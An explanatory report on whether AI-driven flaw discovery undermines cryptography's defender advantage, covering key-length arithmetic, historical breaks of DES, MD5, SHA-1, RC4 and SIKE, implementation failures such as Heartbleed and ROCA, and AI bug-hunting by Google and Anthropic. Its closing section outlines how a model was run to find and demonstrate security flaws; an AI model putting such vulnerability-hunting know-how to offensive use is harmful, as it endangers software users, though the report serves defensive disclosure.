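# Does AI vulnerability discovery weaken the defender's advantage in cryptography?

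## Why cryptography was thought to favor the defender

Cryptography uses mathematics to protect stored data and messages, even when an adversary can read, copy or alter what people send each other. A web browser uses it to hide a card number from everyone except the shop, and a phone uses it to check that a software update came from the manufacturer. Every use involves a defender, who wants a message to stay secret or unaltered, and a possible attacker, who wants to read or forge it.

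In most of computer security the attacker has the easier job, since a large program may contain thousands of mistakes and the attacker needs only one. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier recalled in *Internet Subversion* that engineers had long seen internet security as an arms race in which attackers had most of the advantages. Cryptography was thought to be an exception. A field is defense-dominant when protecting something takes far less work than defeating the protection. In cryptography, a user could make a key slightly longer and multiply the attacker's work beyond what the attacker could do.

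AI systems that search for flaws have put cryptography's reputation for favoring the defender in doubt. They have found bugs in cryptographic code. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had also found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. How much of the reputation survives depends on what people originally claimed and which parts of a system they claimed it for.

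### Keys, ciphers and hard problems

An encryption algorithm, or cipher, uses a string of random bits, called a key, to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. Designers normally publish the algorithm, and only the key is secret, so security depends on attackers being unable to guess or compute the key.

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share the same key. The usual choice is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles each 128-bit block of data in a series of nearly identical rounds, with ten rounds for a 128-bit key and fourteen for a 256-bit key. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. People trust it because cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, have tried and failed to break it. Cryptanalysts also attack versions with fewer rounds. These reduced-round attacks don't endanger anyone's data, but they show how far the best known techniques are from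 breaking the full cipher.

Two people who have never met have no shared key, and sending one over the network would reveal it to any eavesdropper. Public-key cryptography, which researchers developed in the 1970s, solves this problem by giving each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Web connections use public-key cryptography mostly for key exchange. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both sides arrive at the same secret number, which supplies the key for a fast symmetric cipher. To create a digital signature, the holder of the private key uses it and the document to compute a number that nobody else could feasibly produce. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

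The public and private keys are mathematically related, so an attacker with unlimited time could always compute the private key from the public one. Security depends on a hard problem, meaning a mathematical problem that people believe, but have not proved, takes too much computation to solve. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the discrete logarithm problem. Its users agree on a curve, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule, and on a starting point G. The private key is a large number k, and the public key is the point Q = kG, the sum of k copies of G. The hard problem is computing k from Q, although computing Q from k is quick. Much of the world's traffic relies on two curves, P-256 and Curve25519.

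A large quantum computer would break both systems. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that it could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently, and longer keys would slow it only modestly. Post-quantum cryptography is the response to this threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes it as algorithms meant to survive a quantum computer that does not exist yet. These algorithms run on ordinary computers and must resist attacks from ordinary computers too. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. To break them, an attacker essentially has to find an unusually short step between grid points, or the grid point nearest to a given spot. Because engineers have less experience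 with these schemes, many systems use a hybrid of an old scheme and a new one, so that the connection should stay secret if either holds.

### What a longer key costs each side

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker could test 10^18 keys a second. This overestimates the attacker's speed, because the largest supercomputers perform on the order of 10^18 elementary calculations a second, and testing one key takes many calculations.

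| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them at 10^18 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10.8 trillion years |
| 129 bits | 6.8 × 10^38 | 21.6 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.7 × 10^51 years |

On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which for a 128-bit key takes about 400 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need billions of years. Adding one bit to the key doubles the search and adds almost no work for the user. Real ciphers come in fixed key sizes, but the defender's advantage is just as large. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit AES adds four rounds per block, about 40 percent more computation, and multiplies the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10^38.

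Cryptographers state strength as a security level in bits, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. A symmetric cipher's security level equals its key length if the best known attack is to try every key. Schneier (2013) described every cleverer attack as a shortcut that in effect shortens the key. His example was DES, the American standard of the 1970s, which has a 56-bit key. The best attack he cited needed about 2^39 operations, which shortened the key by 17 bits, but it also needed 70 terabytes of text that the attacker already had in both readable and encrypted form. Schneier put the practical limit of key search at the time at somewhat under 80 bits. To be a practical threat, a breakthrough against a 128-bit cipher would therefore have had to shorten the key by at least 48 bits, using only the small amount of such text that an eavesdropper can expect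 to have.

Designers leave that margin deliberately. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), Schneier wrote that they assume there will be breakthroughs when they choose algorithms, and he warned against confusing a publishable result, even a sensational one, with one that lets an attacker decrypt real traffic.

Public-key systems have a less generous exchange rate. A 256-bit elliptic curve has a security level of about 128 bits because the attacker has no need to try all 2^256 private keys. The attacker can instead pick random numbers a and b, compute the point aG + bQ, and repeat with new numbers until the same point turns up twice. Since Q = kG, each of these points equals (a + bk)G. Two different choices that land on the same point therefore give an equation,

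a₁ + b₁k = a₂ + b₂k (modulo the number of points),

which one can normally solve for k with a line of arithmetic. Repeats come early for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Among N equally likely points the first repeat arrives after about 1.25 × √N draws, and the square root of 2^256 is 2^128. John Pollard published a version of this method in 1978 that needs hardly any memory.

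Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no method can do much better than the square root if it uses only the addition rule and no other property of the curve. The proof doesn't cover methods that exploit the structure of a particular curve. For those, the 128-bit rating is based only on the fact that nobody had published one that works on well-chosen curves.

An elliptic curve needs two more bits for each additional bit of security. Users can still handle the extra computation easily. Going from a 256-bit to a 512-bit curve takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic by schoolbook methods, and it raises the attacker's work from 2^128 to 2^256. RSA keys must grow much faster because mathematicians have found factoring methods far faster than naive search. NIST's guidance equates a 3,072-bit RSA key with 128 bits of security and a 15,360-bit key with 256, or about 96 more key bits for each additional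 bit of security. The defender's advantage therefore varies by cryptosystem, and for RSA it had already shrunk a good deal before anyone worried about AI.

As factoring improved, RSA users stayed ahead of attackers by moving from 1,024-bit keys to 2,048 bits and beyond. This works as long as the computation needed to break a key still grows steeply with its length. Shor's quantum algorithm removes that steep growth, so any key long enough to be safe would be too long to use.

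### Where the claim came from

This way of comparing attack with defense comes from the study of war. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis, writing about why states that want only safety still end up in arms races, said the offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. In computing, the offense-defense balance likewise compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. Encryption looked like an extreme case in the defender's favor, because a fraction of a cent of computation offset any sum an attacker could spend on guessing keys. It also met Jervis's other condition for a peaceful world, that states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since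 one person's longer key threatens nobody else.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in an essay of December 30, 2016 that cryptography is one of the very few fields in which "adversarial conflict continues to heavily favor the defender." Castles are much easier to destroy than to build, he wrote, but an ordinary person's elliptic-curve keys are "secure enough to resist even state-level actors." He concluded that a system designed in the same spirit should cost far more to disrupt than to use. He rejected proof of work, the mechanism behind Bitcoin, partly because attack and defense cost about the same. He favored proof of stake, in which a blockchain's participants agree on a shared record by putting up deposits that they lose if they cheat, and argued that its penalties could be hundreds or thousands of times the rewards.

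Buterin gave no calculation for the cryptographic half of the comparison, treating it as common knowledge, which it was by 2016. His wording was more careful than later repetitions of it, because "continues" leaves open that the advantage could end. His claim covered the keys, not the computers that hold them, and later in the same essay he listed getting hacked among the things that happen to participants. On December 6, 2026, he called part of Ethereum's own elliptic-curve cryptography "no longer comfortably safe." *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* (Torpey, 2026) reported that he was relying on rumors, not a published attack.

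The claim's other source is Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in the summer of 2013. In an online interview on June 17, a reader asked him whether encrypting email was any use against the NSA. *Just sayin*, a post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, reproduces the exchange. Snowden replied that "encryption works" and counted "properly implemented strong crypto systems" among the few things one can rely on. People often end the quotation there, but he went on to say that endpoint security, meaning the security of the machines at either end of the conversation, was so "terrifically weak" that the NSA could frequently find ways around the encryption.

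Schneier read hundreds of the leaked documents and came to much the same view. He ended a September 2013 essay with the advice "Trust the math." In a blog post from around the same time, *The NSA Is Breaking Most Encryption on the Internet* (2013), he wrote that "the math is good, but math has no agency," whereas code does, and "the code has been subverted." He concluded that the agency mostly got at encrypted data by cheating. It pressed vendors to weaken their products, exploited bad passwords and obsolete protocols, and broke into computers to steal keys.

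This is weaker evidence for the strength of the mathematics than it sounds. An agency that can bypass encryption has little reason to test the mathematics behind it, and Schneier saw only a selection of the NSA's papers. He allowed for this. *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (2013) claims only that the mathematics would remain the most secure part of any encryption system, a comparison that would hold even if the mathematics were merely good. Schneier also thought it very probable that the NSA had techniques unknown to academics.

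He did not trust all of the mathematics equally. He thought a practical break of a modern symmetric cipher was close to fanciful. For public-key systems, he pointed out that no theory limits how powerful the attacker's mathematical tricks can become, and he considered a breakthrough more likely against elliptic curves than in factoring. He advised readers to prefer symmetric cryptography where they could, and he suggested elliptic-curve keys of more than 500 bits. The best-known advocate of trusting the mathematics was therefore especially wary of elliptic curves three years before Buterin chose elliptic-curve keys as his example of the defender's advantage. He has remained optimistic on the whole. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), he contrasted his confidence in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering with the pessimism of the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had been writing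 about the potential for AI to vastly outperform people at breaking both symmetric and public-key ciphers.

### The layers that can fail

A working system has several layers, and an attacker may choose any of them.

| Layer | What belongs to it | What a failure looks like | Does a longer key help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems | Someone finds a faster way to solve it | Yes, if the cost still climbs steeply with size |
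| Algorithm | A cipher or signature scheme, such as AES or ML-DSA | A flaw in the design opens a shortcut | Sometimes |
| Protocol | The sequence of messages in which algorithms do their work, such as TLS for web connections | An attacker replays or alters messages and never has to break an algorithm | Rarely |
| Code | The program that carries all this out | An implementation bug, such as a missing check | No |
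| Physical device | The chip that runs the program | A side channel: timing, power use or other physical behavior gives away a secret | Hardly |
| Deployment | Passwords, key storage, settings, old versions still in service | Someone guesses a password or steals a key | No |

Buterin's example, Snowden's phrase "properly implemented" and Schneier's contrast between math and code all limit the claim that defenders have the advantage to the top two rows of the table. For the other four rows, most of the same people thought attackers had the advantage.

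The reason is in the last column. A longer key adds security only if an attacker has to guess the whole key at once. It doesn't help if a program skips a check, because the check is skipped whether the key has 128 bits or 256. A side channel can be nearly as bad, because it may let an attacker work out the key one piece at a time. If a chip's power use allows someone to test each byte of a 128-bit key separately, finding the key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128, and doubling the key length only doubles that to 8,192.

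The attacker also needs only the easiest way in, so the effort an attack takes is the minimum over all six rows, while the defender has to secure every row and its effort is the sum. If a system has a cipher that takes 2^128 operations to break and a bug that a competent person could find in a month, the bug determines, for practical purposes, how secure the system is.

### Three questions for every layer

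The balance between attacker and defender at each layer depends on how much effort an attack takes compared with the defense, how fast someone can repair a flaw, and whether data already sent is exposed.

Jervis compares offense and defense by how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. For cryptography, the cost of discovering an attack should be counted separately from the cost of using it. An attacker who tries every key must repeat the work for each new key, whereas a bug found once may work against every user of the same software. An AI system that makes discovery cheap therefore matters most where one discovery can be used against many targets. It may also make discovery cheap for defenders, who can search their own code with the same tools. Which side gains more as both improve is a separate question.

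The difficulty of repair varies just as much. The maintainers of a program can often fix a bug in a few lines, although every user then has to install the fix. If someone finds a practical way to solve the hard problem behind an algorithm, everyone has to replace the algorithm, not only in browsers and servers but also in bank cards, cars and industrial equipment whose makers never planned for the change. Many systems have little cryptographic agility, which is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it.

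Encrypted data that has already been sent poses a problem with no close counterpart in ordinary software security. An eavesdropper who cannot read a message today can store it and wait for a way to decrypt it, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Schneier described NSA programs that tapped undersea cables and automatically collected internet traffic on an enormous scale, though he added that records of who talks to whom are much easier to store than the content. Later attacks are less of a problem for signatures, because a forger who breaks a signature scheme in ten years gains little if nobody accepts it by then.

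Encrypted content has no such remedy, and the extent of the loss depends on which layer fails. Modern protocols create a fresh key pair for each connection and delete the private values afterwards, so someone who later steals a server's long-term key still cannot decrypt recordings of earlier connections. This precaution, called forward secrecy, fails if an attacker can solve the hard problem behind the key exchange, because the recordings contain the public values and the attacker can compute the private ones from them.

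The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the resulting deadline to an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number needed to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and z the number until someone has a working attack. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will be exposed too early. A hospital that must keep its records private for 25 years and needs eight years to change its systems is vulnerable to any attack that arrives within the next 33 years.

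## How encryption failed before AI

Mosca's deadline depends on how many years remain before someone has a working attack, which nobody can measure in advance. The best guide is how long earlier algorithms lasted after cryptographers first found a flaw in them. Several lasted more than a decade, and one was broken within a month of a favorable official review. But most failures of encrypted systems had little to do with the algorithms. Programmers made mistakes in the code or generated keys badly, and users usually learned of the danger only once an attack was possible.

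### Failures of mathematics and design

| Algorithm | Purpose | First public warning | First practical public attack | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Encryption | 1975 | 1998 | 23 years |
| MD5 | Fingerprints of files, for signatures | 1993 | 2004 | 11 years |
| SHA-1 | Fingerprints of files, for signatures | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years |
| RC4 | Encryption | 1995 | 2001 on Wi-Fi, 2015 on web connections | 6 and 20 years |
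| Rainbow | Post-quantum signatures | 2020 | 2022 | 16 months |
| SIKE | Post-quantum key exchange | 2017, for variants only | 2022 | None for the version proposed |

DES failed because its key was too short. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, suspected this when the American government published the proposed standard on March 17, 1975. In his *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalled first estimating that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their analysis in 1977, they had lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day. Government experts disagreed. In a 1977 workshop report from the agency now called NIST, they estimated that the machine would cost at least $72 million and be completed in 1990, which was still well within the life of the standard.

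The estimates kept falling. In 1993 Michael Wiener designed on paper a machine that would cost under $1 million and recover a key every three hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, announced that it had built a key-search machine for less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken a little under five days.

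NIST adopted AES as the replacement for DES in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005. Diffie had predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment, and he was at least partly right. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) cites a network file system that still encrypted with DES in 2013, when anyone could have a DES key cracked within a day for less than $100.

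MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Signature schemes sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If someone finds a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one file is also valid for the other. Because of the birthday effect, which also helps attackers against elliptic curves, finding a collision by trial takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit fingerprint, which is 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

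Cryptographers found a flaw in MD5's central component in 1993, a year after its publication, and a more serious one in 1996, according to Turner and Chen's *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (2011). Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first two complete files with the same MD5 fingerprint in 2004. Marc Stevens has tabulated how many operations the best attack required each year. The number dropped from 2^64 to 2^40 in 2004, a factor of about 17 million, and reached 2^16 by 2009, which takes a fraction of a second. In *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*, Stevens wrote that the 1993 result should have been an important warning against adopting MD5 so widely.

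The early collisions consisted of random-looking data, and many people doubted that an attacker could do much with them. In 2007 Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger found a way to make two files collide even if they began with different text of the attacker's choosing. A year later Stevens and others used an improved version of the method to create a fake certification authority. Certification authorities are organizations whose signatures browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Microsoft and several governments then barred them from using MD5 signatures, starting January 15, 2009.

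Microsoft overlooked one of its own services, which licensed remote-access software and still used MD5. In 2012 investigators found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had used an MD5 collision, apparently in February 2010, to forge a certificate that seemed to come from Microsoft. That was 17 years after the first warning about MD5 and six years after the first public collision. Stevens described the forgery in a 2012 statement from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, and added that the service had let customers sign code even without a collision. Microsoft had therefore set up the service badly, in addition to relying on a weak algorithm.

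MD5 still made it hard to find a file that matches a fingerprint someone else has already chosen. This is a different problem from finding a collision, and when Turner and Chen wrote, the best method took about 2^123.4 operations. They told engineers to stop using MD5 for signatures but did not think it urgent to replace it in some other uses.

Defenders had more time to replace SHA-1, and they took longer to do it. In 2005 Wang and colleagues described an attack that would take 2^69 calculations, about 2,000 times fewer than trial and error. Schneier judged it "just on the far edge of feasibility with current technology," as quoted in TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack* (2017). Researchers at CWI and Google produced an actual collision in February 2017. Google (2017) reported that it took about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, with 6,500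 years of processor time for the first phase and 110 years of graphics-processor time for the second. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting SHA-1 website certificates a month earlier. But NIST, which had urged a rapid move to newer hash functions in 2006, does not plan to finish the transition until the end of 2030, 25 years after the first attack.

RC4 is a cipher that turns a key into a stream of random-looking bytes, which the sender combines with the message. In 1995 Andrew Roos pointed out that, for some keys, the first bytes of the stream reveal information about the key. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that a related weakness endangered WEP, the first security standard for Wi-Fi, and within weeks other researchers had recovered a real network's key. The attack didn't work on web connections, which set up their keys differently. In 2013 RC4 still protected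 about half of all encrypted web traffic, partly because websites had gone back to it to avoid a flaw in how older versions of TLS, the web's encryption protocol, used other ciphers. The internet's standards body banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015. That summer Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed they could recover a login cookie from an RC4-encrypted connection in about 75 hours.

Rainbow and SIKE were candidates in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards. Rainbow's security depended on the difficulty of solving large systems of quadratic equations. NIST named it a finalist in July 2020. That October, Ward Beullens published attacks that brought it below its promised security level, and in February 2022 he reported that an ordinary laptop could recover a private key for the smallest version in a weekend. Larger keys would have restored the security but made an already bulky scheme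 less attractive, and NIST did not standardize it.

SIKE still looked promising when NIST chose it for further study on July 5, 2022. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a kind of map, between two elliptic curves. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it. The attack took an hour on a laptop, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic's post about weaknesses that an AI system had found in HAWK, another candidate, and elsewhere. Breaking the largest version of SIKE, which was supposed to be as strong as 256-bit AES, took less than a day, and no practical increase in key length would have made SIKE secure.

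Christophe Petit had given a partial warning in 2017. The key exchange requires each side to reveal how its secret map acts on certain points, and Petit used this extra information to break some modified versions of the scheme, but not the version proposed to NIST. Castryck and Decru combined the same information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so the decisive mathematics had been available for 25 years. The general problem of finding isogenies is still hard without the extra information. SIKE was not yet a standard, and although Google and Cloudflare had tested it on real web connections in 2019, they used it in a hybrid with Curve25519, so those connections stayed protected.

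The delays in the table had different causes. Everyone knew the attack on DES in 1975, but it wasn't practical until hardware became cheap enough. Engineers could forecast that from chip prices, and several did. With MD5 and SIKE, the attackers were missing an idea, and nobody can predict from price trends when someone will have one. MD5's users had 11 years of warning only in the sense that experts were uneasy. The measured difficulty of finding a collision hardly changed until 2004, when it suddenly fell by 24 bits. SIKE is therefore less of an exception than it appears from the dates. SHA-1's delay had both kinds of cause, because an early theoretical attack was followed by 12 years of better methods and cheaper computing.

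### Failures around sound mathematics

In 2006, while trying to silence warnings from a debugging tool, a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code that fed randomness into OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library. Afterwards, almost the only input that varied from one new key to the next was a process number. That left about 32,768 possible keys of each type and length on a given kind of computer, few enough for anyone to list. The flaw went unnoticed for some 20 months, until Luciano Bello found it in May 2008.

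Installing the corrected software did not repair the keys people had already made, and people had moved some of those keys to machines that never ran Debian. Scott Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily after the announcement and found weak keys on 751 of them. Almost six months later, 30 percent of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable.

Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's private memory, which could contain passwords and private keys. The flaw first appeared in a version released in March 2012, and OpenSSL's developers fixed it on April 7, 2014. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) wrote in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* that up to 66 percent of websites were vulnerable. That figure is an upper limit because it corresponds to the market share of the two web servers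 that commonly used OpenSSL, and not every site running them had the faulty version. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable.

Most large sites patched Heartbleed within days. They also needed new keys, because an intruder could have copied the old ones without leaving a trace. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites that Durumeric and colleagues tracked replaced their certificates in the following weeks, and one in seven of those kept the old private key.

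In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated the primes for RSA keys by a shortcut that gave them a recognizable structure. The researchers estimated that an attacker could use this structure to factor a 2,048-bit key for $20,000 to $40,000 of computing, while factoring a properly made key of that length is far out of reach. Infineon had been selling chips with the shortcut since at least 2012, and they had passed official security certification.

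The group confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be hundreds of times larger. Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards, which its citizens used to sign contracts and use public services. In November 2017 the government suspended the cards' certificates, and cardholders installed an update that switched the cards to elliptic-curve keys. Estonia could do this because the cards already supported a second algorithm and could accept updates over the internet. Owners of some other affected devices had to replace them.

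Dual EC was a random number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST standardized in 2006. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever had chosen its two constants might hold a secret number that would let them predict all its output. The warning was public and accurate, but it had little effect for six years. RSA Security kept Dual EC as the default in one of its products. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, after newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had planted the weakness.

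In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of the constants in Juniper's version of Dual EC, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. There is no public count of how many systems used Dual EC or how many messages were read because of it.

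None of these failures made factoring or discrete logarithms any easier. The underlying algorithms were sound both when Debian's OpenSSL keys were predictable and when Infineon's chips implemented RSA incorrectly.

### Where most flaws are

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure occurs, and three groups of researchers have tried to count the failures. The oldest study is *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who was advising bank customers suing over cash-machine withdrawals they denied making. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, reviewed victims' statements and searched the literature. He found that most frauds came from errors in implementation and management, and hardly any from cryptanalysis or other technical attacks.

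A later magazine version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reported that, of hundreds of documented security failures at cash machines, only two involved skilled technical attackers, and neither of those had broken a cipher. The three main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, thefts of cards from the mail and thefts by bank staff. One large London bank wrote the customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie it to the account number. Thieves discovered that, without breaking the encryption, they could change the account number on their own card to a stranger's and withdraw the stranger's money with their own PIN. Anderson's cases came from lawsuits and interviews, not from a random sample, but the disproportion is so large that a better sample would be unlikely to reverse it.

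Lazar and colleagues examined 269 flaws that the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had labeled as cryptographic between January 2011 and May 2014. They left out another 68 that were irrelevant or too poorly described. Of the 269, 17 percent were in cryptographic libraries and 83 percent were in applications, whose programmers had mostly misused a library or never called one. In 79 cases, or 29 percent, the application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it.

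Seven of the 269 flaws were in the code for a basic algorithm, and those were weak keys, timing leaks and one programming error. The catalogue lists flaws in software, so it would not normally include a new mathematical attack. Old mathematical failures appear indirectly, in 37 cases where software used a weak or obsolete algorithm such as MD5, DES or RC4 years after cryptographers had advised against it.

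Library flaws are fewer but affect much more software, because thousands of programs depend on the same code. Lazar and colleagues described a bug that had broken certificate checks for more than ten years in GnuTLS, a library used by hundreds of software packages. Blessing and colleagues concentrated on libraries and collected 312 CVE entries for eight of them from 2010 to 2020. They counted all types of flaws, including those like Heartbleed that the catalogue doesn't label as cryptographic.

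About 27 percent of the flaws that could be classified were cryptographic. Another 37 percent were memory-handling errors, which occur in any large program written in C or C++, the languages used for all eight libraries. Among the most severe flaws, the cryptographic share was only 4 to 11 percent, depending on the scoring system. In the three libraries with usable data, the median flaw remained exploitable for 4.18 years, from the release that introduced it to the release that fixed it. Many users were exposed for longer because they installed updates late.

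These counts depend on who files reports, a weakness that Blessing and colleagues documented themselves. OpenSSL had 153 entries, while BoringSSL, a version of OpenSSL that Google maintains for its own use, had one. BoringSSL had inherited many of the same flaws, but the catalogue did not list them under its name. The percentages are therefore more trustworthy than the counts. An expanded version of the study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), gave similar results. Memory errors had caused or worsened 48.4 percent of the flaws in C and C++ libraries. Across all the libraries, cryptographic design and implementation accounted for 27.5 percent of flaws and side channels for 19.4 percent. More than a third of the flaws were in code for SSL and TLS. Weaknesses in protocols themselves, such as Needham-Schroeder, KRACK and Terrapin, are a separate problem.

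Encryption has failed far more often because of bugs in code than because of weaknesses in the mathematics. A handful of libraries accumulated hundreds of known flaws in a single decade, while practical breaks of widely used algorithms are rare enough to list in a short table. But a broken algorithm is much harder to replace than a bug is to fix. Replacing MD5 and SHA-1 took longer than the time between the first warnings about them and the practical breaks.

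### Survivors and secrets

The long warnings in the table come from algorithms that lasted long enough to become famous. Weak designs usually fail within months of publication, before anyone depends on them, and the average excludes them. NIST accepted 69 post-quantum proposals in 2017, and cryptanalysts broke several within weeks. Algorithms based on newer mathematics may fail more like those proposals than like DES. Rainbow and SIKE had both survived years of public review before they were broken.

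Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Every important algorithm accumulates papers reporting partial weaknesses, and most of these never lead to a practical attack. In 2011, for example, researchers found an attack on full AES-128 that takes about 2^126 operations instead of 2^128, which is still impractical 15 years later. A cryptographer reading about MD5's weakness in 1993 could not be sure whether it would lead to a practical attack.

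Secrecy is the more serious limit, because intelligence agencies do not publish their breaks. IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, when they worked on DES in 1974, but they kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it only around 1990. More recently, Stevens expected to find that Flame's makers had used the collision program his group released in June 2009, but he found an unpublished variant. He thought its development might have begun before that release. *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware* (2015) confirmed that the method differs from those in the public literature. Practical attacks may therefore have been possible before the dates the table gives for them, and some of the warnings may have come after the attacks they warned about.

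## Bugs in cryptographic code found by AI

Since 2024, people using AI systems have reported dozens of previously unknown flaws in the code libraries that other programs use for encryption. Anthropic traced the ones its Claude models found to mistakes in implementing the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves. Such bugs affect how easily someone can get around the keys, but they do not refute what Buterin wrote about keys.

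### How an AI system looks for bugs

Fuzzing has for years been the main automatic way to find such mistakes. It involves feeding a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Someone must first write a small program, called a fuzz target, that passes the random data to a particular function, and a function without a target may go untested. Fuzzing can also run every line of a function and still miss a bug that appears only under certain settings.

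In 2023, Google had a language model draft fuzz targets and fix the errors that stopped them from compiling (Google, 2024). By November 2024, the model also ran the targets, corrected its own mistakes and sorted the resulting crashes. The new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 flaws, although those projects had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was a memory error in OpenSSL, which The Hacker News (2024) listed with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix on October 16. Google thought the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written target could have found it. The search itself was still ordinary fuzzing, and the AI only determined which code was tested.

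Newer systems read the code. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that interprets data from the internet would get a 5. Separate copies of the model then started on different files so that hundreds of them would not all report the same bug.

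Each copy of the model read its file and formed a hypothesis about a possible bug, such as a missing length check. It tested the hypothesis by running the program, adding debugging code if necessary, and then either reported no bug or wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important, which removed many trivial ones. Human experts reproduced the most severe bugs before Anthropic told the maintainers. A model can also draft the fix.

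Some kinds of bugs are easier to confirm than others. If a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, a testing tool called AddressSanitizer detects the error as it happens, so false alarms are unlikely. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. A logic bug is harder to confirm because the program runs normally but gives the wrong answer. Fuzzers mostly miss such bugs, and finding one requires knowing what the code is supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish intended behavior from actual behavior, but they had no near-perfect way to check its reports of logic bugs.

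This matters for cryptography because much of a cryptographic library's job is to reject invalid input, such as a forged signature or an altered message, and the library doesn't crash when it wrongly accepts one.

The clearest published cost figures are for software other than cryptographic code. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, which comes to a few hundred dollars of computing per finding, not counting the experts' time. One finding was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, cost about $10,000.

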